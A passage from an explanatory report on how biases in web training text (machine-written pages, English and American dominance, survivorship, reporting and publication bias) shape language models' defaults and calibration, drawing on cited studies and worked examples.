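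| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

A developer could avoid much of the machine-written text by preferring well-connected sites and universities. But the least connected sites include most of the web's small businesses and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Dropping the least connected sites would remove ordinary people's writing along with the generated text and give institutions a larger share of what remains.

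Current quality scores may not help much in filtering out machine-written text. In the three corpora examined in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, the estimated probability that a text was machine-written rose sharply in recent years, while the corpora's own quality scores stayed fairly stable. Machine-written text is usually fluent and well organised, so a filter that selects for those traits would probably keep it.

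A person with a language model can publish thousands of pages a day, so there is now little limit on how much text one person can add to the web. If those pages share the phrasing and habits of a few popular assistants, they also add very few independent voices. A corpus that ends in 2020 avoids this problem but contains nothing about the years since. Olmo 3's web text stops in late 2024. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues report, about 16% of English-only pages would have contained machine-written text by January 2025, before any filtering.

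### English and other languages

English is the largest language in Common Crawl by a wide margin. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists 30 languages, giving each one's share of pages in the March 2026 crawl and its number of first- and second-language speakers. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two.

| Language | Share of crawled pages | Speakers (millions) | Percentage points of the crawl per 100 million speakers |
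|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | over 1,500 | 2.7 |
| German | 5.98% | 135 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 125 | 4.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99% | 1,100 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 560 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 | 0.18 |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 85 | 0.06 |

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 18.5% of the world's speakers but 42.1% of crawled pages. For Chinese the figures are 14.3% and 5.6%, and for Arabic 4.1% and 0.7%. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but it makes up only 0.2% of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a collection of Indian web text.

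German and Japanese, however, have more pages per speaker than English, and German has about 77 times as many per speaker as Tamil. These differences follow wealth and early internet access at least as closely as they follow whether the language is English. English ranks lower than German and Japanese partly because many of its 1.5 billion speakers learned it at school and write mostly in another language.

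Burkert and colleagues point out that the figures for languages in non-Latin scripts are probably too low, because the language-identification program often fails to recognise them. Correcting this could change the numbers for Tamil or Khmer, but it could hardly close a gap of 77 to 1. Much Chinese writing may also be inside apps that an outside crawler can't enter, in which case the skew arises at the crawling stage.

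Other counts of English differ because they measure different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts sites instead of pages, and reported English on 49.5% of them in August 2026. In Visokay and colleagues' sample, 35.9% of pages were entirely in English and another 25% combined it with another language. Those shares have changed little since 2019. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is over-represented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to crawl.

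Developers then add to the tilt, often on purpose. The Olmo 3 team discarded every page that a classifier scored below 0.65 for English, a step that can also remove English written in Asia. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports, from the developers' own documents, that English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and about 90% for Meta's Llama 2. To turn a crawl that is 41% English into a corpus that is 90% English, a developer has to keep English pages at about thirteen times the rate of other pages. For those two models, the choice of what to keep probably mattered more than the web's imbalance.

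The datasets that developers share with one another are mostly in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* also measures datasets on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. English-only datasets account for 57.4% of the volume and 79.4% of all downloads. Their share of downloads was lower in November 2025, at 67.6%, while collections that combine English with other languages had gained.

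A corpus in English can include more than English and American opinion. Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos write a great deal of English online, and translators have put much of the world's literature into it. But people tend to write in English when they expect strangers to read them. A grandmother in Chennai who writes to her family about an arranged marriage probably does so in Tamil, and she is likely to explain it differently from a journalist describing the custom for readers abroad.

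### American English as the default

Nayeem and Rafiei also examined which kind of English a corpus contains. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, including spellings such as "color" and "colour" and words such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the pair's total uses.

American and British English differ in more than spelling, so the researchers also built a program that looks up how often phrases of two to five words appear in American and British books. Phrases more common in American books count toward an American score, and the others toward a British one. The program correctly classified 93% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC.

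| Corpus | American share: spelling | American share: vocabulary | American share: wider phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (books) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

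American forms are ahead in every corpus by all three measures. They are also ahead in all 21 public post-training datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei checked, where they make up 76% of the matched forms overall. Post-training on such data would strengthen the preference for American English.

Whether American spelling is over-represented depends on the comparison. Nayeem and Rafiei test the corpora against an even split between American and British spelling, which does not follow from the makeup of any population of English speakers. Americans make up about 83% of the combined population of the United States and Britain, so a corpus with 75% American spelling slightly under-represents them relative to that population. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand also inherited British conventions, and Americans are fewer than a quarter of the world's English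 speakers. Relative to everyone who uses English, American forms are probably well over-represented.

The models themselves also favour American forms. Nayeem and Rafiei tested five base models and their post-trained versions on pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. They kept the pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, then calculated the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence lower probability. The British versions had higher averages in all ten models. The difference was larger after post-training in all five families, as one would expect if the post-training data favoured American forms too.

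Spelling has no bearing on good judgment, but the result is useful because spelling is easy to trace. A writer's nationality also affects what she assumes about guns, health insurance and when children should leave home, and those assumptions are harder for a program to count than spelling. If American pages supply most of the spelling, they probably supply many of the assumptions as well.

### How far the tilt reaches a model's answers

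*Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a model's values are closer to those of some countries than others. They compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, with answers from people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70. The result fits the tilt in the training text, but the model had also been through post-training, so the study can't show how much of the resemblance came from the corpus. The models it tested are now several generations old.

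Users can ask a model for a different variety of English. Nayeem and Rafiei had ten models answer everyday and encyclopaedic questions in about 50 words, first in plain English and then in British English. With plain English, their program classed between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American. When they asked for British English, the share fell to between 30% and 51% in the seven larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stayed between 63% and 70% in the three smallest, which include StableLM 2, a model from a British company.

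The program wrongly classed some of the remaining answers as American, but it classed only about 10% of the BBC's passages that way, so such mistakes would not explain a share of 40%. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may follow the request more closely. The experiment changed only the variety of English. Asking in Hindi or Arabic might also change the opinions in an answer, which a test of spelling and phrasing can't detect.

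More recently, Burkert and colleagues tested how well over 50 models handle different languages by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back again. Three language models, checked against professional translators, judged how much of the meaning survived. Average quality closely followed a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 when the share is measured on a logarithmic scale.

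Each tenfold increase in a language's share of the crawl is associated with about the same gain in model quality in that language. Fijian, with 0.0001% of crawled pages, could therefore gain about as much from a rise to 0.001% as Spanish could from a rise to nearly half the crawl. If the relation is causal, a small amount of new text improves quality far more in a neglected language than in a large one. The relation may be only partly causal, because developers also put more post-training and testing into languages with more text. The gap between large and small languages has been narrowing with each generation of models.

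The same models were poor at noticing grammatical mistakes. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to mislead a model, choosing ones that weaker models failed on, and the researchers kept the hardest. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Low scores were to be expected given how the sentences were chosen, so the type of mistake is more informative than the score. Models tended to accept ungrammatical sentences rather than reject correct ones. A model can write fluently in Finnish and still miss an error that a native speaker would catch, and a user who knows no Finnish would have no way to tell.

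## Stories that survive and failures that go unrecorded

People still copy Aristotle, while an ordinary parish priest's sermons sit in an archive. A story can also be lost before anyone decides whether to copy it. To survive, it needs someone who lives through the events and can describe them, someone who thinks them worth describing, and someone who keeps the text. A sailor may drown, come home and see nothing in the voyage worth writing down, or keep a diary that his grandchildren throw away. A web crawler finds nothing in any of these cases, but the reason the stories are missing affects which mistakes people make when they rely on the ones that remain.

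The loss matters for wisdom, which includes seeing that things could have turned out otherwise.

### Survivors' accounts

Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from the cases that survived, because the others left no record. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied aircraft damage in the Second World War and had to work from the planes that came back. If those planes have few holes around the engine, it may be because planes hit there usually crash, not because engines are seldom hit.

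Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that managers who study other companies can mostly observe only those still in business, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. He argues that this makes risky practices look good, even if they have no effect on average performance.

Suppose that 200 firms start with $1 million each. Half of them gamble on an untested product and half play safe.

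| | Gamblers | Safe firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that survive | 20 | 80 |
| Final value of each survivor | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| Final value of each failed firm | 0 | 0 |
| Average final value of all 100 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |

Someone who reads only the survivors' accounts will learn that gamblers ended up with more than two and a half times as much as cautious firms. Even if every account is truthful, gambling is still bad advice, because firms that gamble lose 20% on average, while cautious firms gain 20%.

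The reader compares the final value of a surviving firm in each group, but a founder who cares about the average outcome should first multiply each value by the share of firms in that group that survive. With these survival rates, the reader picks the wrong strategy whenever a surviving gambler is worth between $1.5 million and $6 million. The upper limit is four times the lower one because safe firms are four times as likely to survive.

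Of the survivors, 80 played safe and only 20 gambled, but a reader can use this clue only if they know that equal numbers of firms tried each strategy. The business press may remove even this clue, because a publisher who wants books about firms that at least doubled in value would commission twenty, all about gamblers.

Denrell's claim also covers practices that are merely risky. Suppose risk-takers are equally likely to gain or lose 60%, cautious firms all break even, and any firm that loses more than half its value closes. The average return is zero for both groups, yet every risk-taker still in business is up 60%.

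### What people think worth telling

Survivors leave out most of what happens to them, because their listeners already know it or wouldn't care. Reporting bias is the resulting difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme looked for it in Google's phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006 (*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, 2013). "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". People mentioned somebody's eyes 18 million times and somebody's spleen 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both.

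Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes with US travel statistics for 2006. The last column of the table gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, but people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The mentions include crashes from other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for rough comparisons between vehicles.

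Gordon and Van Durme see two main causes. Speakers leave out what a listener can infer, such as that a man they met has two legs. The philosopher Paul Grice treated this omission as a rule of conversation. Speakers also talk about what interests people, so a report on a forest fire counts the homes lost but not the chipmunks killed.

These habits can mislead a program that treats its records as a fair sample. Cyc was an attempt to write down common sense by hand. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, it once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its records from that time were.

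Reporting bias can favor successes or failures. Web text contains "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners. It also contains more about plane crashes than safe landings. Ordinary events tend to go unrecorded. Writing about marriage probably describes far more affairs than uneventful evenings, so someone who learned about marriage only by reading might recommend drastic remedies for ordinary troubles.

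Text does reveal some of what people leave unsaid. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A model that learns to predict such sentences can pick up the expectation behind them. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that early language models' ability to generalise helped them judge the plausibility of common things that people rarely mention. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare things, which amplified the bias in their training text.

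### Trials that journals never published

In medicine, researchers can sometimes count the unpublished trials because a regulator has the full list. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched for journal articles on the same trials and compared the results.

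| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Journal article conveyed a positive result | Journal article conveyed a negative or questionable result | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but the results were positive in 48 of the 51 journal articles, or 94%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the journals, with increases of 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

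Unpublished trials account for only about half the difference between the 51% of all trials that the FDA judged positive and the 94% of published trials that journals reported as positive. If every article on the 51 published trials had agreed with the FDA, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. The other half of the difference comes from eleven articles that presented a negative or questionable result as positive. A model trained on the journals would therefore see no record of some failures and would learn from articles that reported others as successes.

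Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies and researchers had failed to submit their results or journals had rejected them. Reporting seems to have improved since. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals had published all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants, and 7 of the 15 negative ones, with conclusions that matched the FDA's. In the original study, journals had done so for only 3 of the 36 negative or questionable trials.

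Psychology has a similar problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Some of this difference may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt. But Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results (those that found no effect), so journal rejection can't explain why those results went unpublished.

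### Which texts people keep

Ancient Roman literature is the standard example of selective preservation. Schneier and Palmer claim that Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and that his work contains 70% of all surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". They conclude that readers believe Romans cared deeply about their republic partly because one man wrote so much of what survives. If both figures are right, Cicero used the word about 21 times as often per page as the other surviving authors.

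Schneier and Palmer give no source for either number. The 10% is plausible for the literature of ancient Rome, since Cicero's surviving works run to roughly a million words and that literature as a whole is probably between five and ten times as large. It can't apply to everything in Latin, because churches, universities and courts went on writing it for more than a thousand years after the fall of Rome. The 70% is harder to judge, and is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. *Res publica* could also mean the state or public business in general, and Romans went on using it under the emperors, so a count would depend on which uses the researcher included.

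Much of Cicero's writing survives, partly because generations of teachers used his prose as a model of good Latin. But his main work of political philosophy, *De re publica*, was largely lost until 1819, when Angelo Mai, the Vatican's librarian, recovered much of it from a manuscript. A scribe had washed off the text and written a commentary on the Psalms over it.

Schneier and Palmer also mention the Norse sagas, which led later readers to imagine a society of Viking warriors. That error has a different cause. Poets rarely described the farming majority, so better archives would not have prevented it.

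Selective preservation may improve a corpus, because people have reason to copy texts that help them, and centuries of copying could concentrate good advice. But people also copy texts for their style, for religious reasons or because they are on a syllabus. The web has had little time for this kind of selection. A bankrupt company's account of its plans is probably among the first pages to disappear.

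### Do models expect too much success?

A model trained on these records might predict success too often. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o was the best of several general language models at predicting trial results, but that all of them struggled to identify trials with negative outcomes. HINT, a system built for the task, was much better at recognising failures. Missing them could be expensive because, as Lee notes, over 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved.

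The result is consistent with models having inherited publication bias, but doesn't establish it, because post-training might also make a model encouraging. Lee proposes measuring publication bias separately in several medical fields and checking whether models make the largest errors where the bias is greatest, but has not run this test.

Other evidence comes from psychology experiments run on language models instead of people. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects. But the models often produced larger effects than people had, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original study had found none. *This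 human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also describes a tendency to overestimate, and discusses proposals to use simulations mainly for ranking interventions, such as choosing which of twenty reminder letters to test on people.

A model might exaggerate effects because it absorbed a literature full of positive results, but a simpler explanation is that its simulated people vary too little. Psychologists usually measure an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within each group. If a treatment changes people's average answer by half a point and their answers have a standard deviation of one point, the effect is 0.5. If a model reproduces the half-point change exactly but its simulated people are only half as varied, the effect doubles to 1.0.

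A revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) uses a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to simulate five experiments. When Opus had detailed interviews or survey answers from the participants, the simulated effect sizes correlated with the real ones at above 0.9. The simulated effects were still larger than the real ones, partly because the simulated answers varied too little. Five experiments are too few to put much weight on the correlations.

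*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) suggests that the positive results published in journals don't fully determine what language models produce. The paper compared simulated results with attempts to repeat the same studies on people. The models seldom reproduced findings that had failed with people, but they did reproduce some of those that had held up. A model that merely repeated the published literature would have reproduced both kinds. The training data may have included reports of the failed attempts, or the models may predict human behaviour well enough to produce results that differ from those in the original papers.

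The evidence from finance is thinner. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that survivorship bias in financial text can become a preference in the model, and cites a finding that language models tend to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts. Large companies are survivors, but they also get far more coverage than small ones, so familiarity alone could explain the preference.

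*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) is about AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and judge the results. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan estimates the gap at 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%), taking the 36% from an attempt to repeat 100 studies. A failed repetition doesn't prove the original claim false, so the real gap may be smaller. Chauhan argues that these AI systems would more than double the distortion, but this figure comes from multiplying three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), not from measuring a working system.

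### Failures that do leave a record

Many failures leave plenty of text behind. Air-accident investigators publish long reports, engineers write post-mortems of system failures, newspapers print obituaries, and courts record disputes between partners in bankrupt firms. The web also has many articles that explain survivorship bias, often using the example of Wald's aeroplanes. A model's training text can therefore include both the distorted stories and the standard warnings about them, which is the best reason to think the model could correct for the distortion.

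These records also have gaps. Obituaries favour prominent people, and courts give judgment only in disputes that the parties couldn't settle. People who write post-mortems know the outcome, too. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004), Denrell says that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same. More text about failed firms won't correct this if the writers have already fitted their descriptions to the outcome.

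A list made before anyone knew the outcome is more useful. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the FDA's files included the failures, and a register of new companies would likewise help with Denrell's problem by including those that later failed. Such lists show how many tried, which survivors' stories leave out. They are often public, but a failed trial may appear once in a register while journalists and bloggers discuss a successful one in hundreds of articles.

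Two studies offer evidence on whether models use these warnings. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) gave GPT-4 and business students a puzzle about a company's training course. Employees had volunteered for a pilot and could leave at any time, and those who finished reported a 23% rise in productivity. When the company made the course compulsory, productivity fell by 8%. Without a hint, GPT-4 explained what had gone wrong in 14 of 15 attempts, compared with about 20% of the students.

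The result is weaker evidence of unprompted judgment, because everyone, including GPT-4, had just read a story about survivorship bias that Puranam and colleagues wrote for the study. In the story, shipwrecked sailors praise the dolphins that pushed them to shore, but the dolphins push people in all directions, and the sailors pushed out to sea never return to tell their story. The puzzle also revealed that the course had failed, and the task was to explain why, so it didn't test whether GPT-4 would have doubted the pilot beforehand.

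Malberg and colleagues came closer to testing this in 20 models. They described a manager who has to tell good items from bad ones, such as promising drugs from unpromising ones, and gave the percentage of good items with a certain trait, which was always between 90% and 95%. In one version, the model also saw the percentage for bad items, which was nearly the same, so the trait was almost useless for telling them apart. In the other, it saw only the percentage for good items. In each version, the model rated the trait's importance from 1 to 7. The score is the increase in the rating when the percentage for bad items is missing, divided by the higher of the two ratings.

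The average score was 0.41, among the highest for the 30 biases in the study. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and the largest Llama 3.1 model 0.82, while GPT-3.5 and several small models scored close to zero. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that more capable models were more susceptible to the bias.

The scores are hard to interpret, however. A weak model that rates the trait as important in both versions scores zero, although neither rating is justified. A strong model given both figures rates the trait 1. One figure isn't enough to determine the answer, and if the model picks the midpoint of 4 for that reason, it scores 0.75. GPT-4o's 0.79 is barely higher than that. The scale had no option for "I need to know about the bad ones", which would have been the best answer.

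These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A more direct test would be to give a model the stories of the twenty firms that gambled and survived, ask whether to follow their example, and count how often its reply includes a question about how many firms took the same gamble.

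## How skewed text shapes what a model says

If a model had read about business risk only from the twenty gamblers who survived, it would probably recommend gambling. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, not on whether the text gives good advice. But a web corpus contains many kinds of writers, and a model can imitate any of them, so the most common kind doesn't determine every answer. Developers also change how the model answers in post-training, so the overconfidence of today's assistants could come from the web, from post-training, or from both.

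### Why training reproduces proportions

At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, the number that training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

Suppose that political columns in the corpus continue the words "The minister will" with "resign" 80% of the time and with "survive" the other 20%. If the model gives "resign" a probability of *q* and "survive" the rest, its average loss is

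−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the predicted probability *q* is 0.8, the continuation's frequency in the text. A model that hedged at 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and a nearly certain one, at 0.99, would have a loss of 0.93. For any number of possible continuations, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

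The loss doesn't depend on how often ministers really resign. If only 30% of these ministers resigned, a model that gave "resign" a probability of 30% would be accurate about the ministers but would have a loss of 1.03, worse than any of the others. The model therefore learns the columnists' exaggeration as well as their grammar. In practice, a model only approximates the frequencies in the text, because most contexts occur just once in a corpus and it has to generalise from similar ones.

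### Many voices in one model

The proportions that a model learns are the ones that follow a particular context, and these can differ greatly from the proportions in the whole corpus. A page that begins like a medical journal usually continues like one, however many forum posts the corpus contains. To predict well, a model has to pick up clues about who is writing. In terms of voices,

p(text | context) = Σ p(voice | context) × p(text | voice, context)

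where the sum runs over all the voices. The first factor is the probability that a given voice wrote the context, and the second is the probability that this voice would go on with the text in question. The first factor is proportional to the voice's share of the corpus multiplied by how likely that voice is to produce the context.

Suppose that careful voices make up 10% of a corpus, and the context is a paragraph that weighs two readings of a blood test. If careful writers are 20 times as likely as the others to produce such a paragraph, their weight in what follows is

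(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 / 2.9

or 69%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer voices, and for a context with two independent clues of the same strength.

| Careful voices' share of the corpus | Weight with no clue | Weight with one clue | Weight with two clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 29% |

A skewed corpus affects a model's default, meaning what it writes when the context contains few clues, more than it affects the range of what the model can write. Users can still get a rare voice by supplying enough clues, unless the corpus lacks that voice altogether. But the people who would benefit most from careful advice may be the least able to write a prompt that sounds like a careful doctor.

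The formula holds for any mixture of writers and doesn't imply that a neural network contains a separate part for each voice. There is some evidence that models use such clues. In the trivia results described earlier, GPT-3 answered correctly more often after a doubtful opening than after a confident one.

A clue about who is writing also has to distinguish people who have a quality from people who advertise it. A page that begins "Here is some wise advice about your marriage" is more likely to come from somebody selling a course than from a thoughtful relative, so those words could make a base model's advice worse. Developers can supply more reliable clues by labelling sources during training. Post-training gives most of the probability to a single voice, the helpful assistant, in nearly every context.

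### How sampling can enlarge a majority

To produce text, a program has to choose tokens using the model's probabilities. At a setting called temperature 1, it draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so a 60/40 prediction leads to a 60/40 split in the output. At lower temperatures, the program favours the likelier token. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the likelier token's share becomes

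0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52

or 69%, and the other token's share falls to 31%. At 0.25, the split is about 84 to 16. Close to zero, the program always picks the likelier token, and a minority of 40% vanishes from the output.

Lowering a model's sampling temperature favours the most common next tokens, which may not reflect what most people think. Suppose that 60% of writers support a new airport and begin their sentences in three equally common ways, while the 40% who oppose it all begin with the same slogan. If a model matches these proportions at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the slogan's share from 40% to 57%. A low temperature can therefore favour people who repeat a stock phrase over those who use their own words.

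### When a model outperforms its sources

Favouring the majority can also improve a model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict moves in games from the chess website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They were better than everyone they had learned from, but only at low temperatures.

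With unlimited data, the best possible predictor reproduces the average of its sources, which can't score higher than the best of them. At a low temperature, however, the model plays the move most of its sources favour, which amounts to a majority vote. A weak player makes many reasonable moves and an occasional terrible one. If different players go wrong in different positions, the vote removes most of the terrible moves. In games against a chess program, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 found the best move 29.6% of the time at the lowest temperature, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1.

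This is good evidence for the third premise of the argument for wisdom by default, that mistakes tend to cancel out across a large corpus. It also shows that the premise requires mistakes to be spread out rather than shared. If 40 of 100 players find the best move in a position and the other 60 split evenly over six bad moves, the best move wins with 40 votes to 10 for each bad one. But it loses 60 to 40 if the others all choose the same tempting capture.

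| What the 60 mistaken players do | Best move at temperature 1 | Best move at temperature 0.5 | Best move near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten each choose one of six bad moves | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| All choose the same bad move | 40% | 31% | 0% |

When people share a mistake, a lower temperature makes the model worse than the average of its sources. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers suspect this is because its training games were less varied, since stronger players' errors may have more in common.

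A vote among Tetlock's experts might well produce a better forecast than most of them made individually, but it would still come with their usual certainty, because nearly all of them are overconfident. A model could likewise become more accurate than its sources without expressing any less certainty.

The proof also assumes that every source contributes equally to the data, but prolific writers contribute more of the text on the web. Chess also has best moves. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped ordinary language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages too, but those questions also have definite answers. The most common advice for the woman deciding whether to take a job abroad may be common only because it is easy to give.

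### Confidence in probabilities and in words

Whether assistants learned their overconfidence from the web depends on what "confidence" means. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly calibrated in another, and most users see only the model's words, not its token probabilities.

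A model's wording can sound much more certain than its probabilities warrant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three could tell that the model was guessing, but each date on its own looks like a fact.

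Web text probably contributes to models' habit of stating guesses as facts. People who write about birthdays rarely say that someone may have been born on 7 March. A model that has learned to imitate such pages can spread its probability over dozens of dates and still state one of them without a hedge. Its uncertainty is then visible only when it is asked the same question repeatedly and gives different dates.

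Models would still make factual mistakes if their training text were perfectly representative. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

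### Calibration before post-training

A base model's loss rises whenever it is too sure of the next token, which suggests that its probabilities could be well calibrated even if the authors it learned from were not. A columnist may get no such correction, because his readers may never find out whether he was right.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 Apple study, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. They had each model answer every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They measured the model's confidence as the share of its answers that fell in the largest group. If a model is well calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where that share is 70%. In over 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, nearly all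 the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

A model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by moving a little probability away from its most likely answer whenever it is 70% confident. Nakkiran and colleagues assume, plausibly, that pretraining tends to find improvements this simple, so a trained model should have few of them left. They prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such improvement left.

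A model can make the adjustment only if it can predict its likely answer before it starts writing. A base model usually can't do this when it works through a mathematics problem step by step, and its calibration was poor in those cases. It was underconfident on the easier set of school problems, where its most common answer was nearly always right but only slightly more common than its other answers.

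The explanation also assumes that the test questions and their correct answers resemble part of the training text. If nine out of ten pages that discuss a question repeat the same myth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 90%. Trivia questions rarely reveal this problem because most pages contain the right answers. Questions of judgment have no agreed answers to check against, so these results don't show whether a base model is suitably unsure whether a town should pay for flood defences or new housing.

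### What changes in post-training

Post-training seems to damage this calibration. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero means perfect calibration. The table gives the average gap for each model in percentage points, with the post-trained models tested in their usual chat format.

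| Model | Accuracy (base → post-trained) | Gap in answer probabilities (base → post-trained) | Gap in stated percentages (base → post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 | 34.8 → 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 | 17.3 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 | 45.4 → 65.4 |
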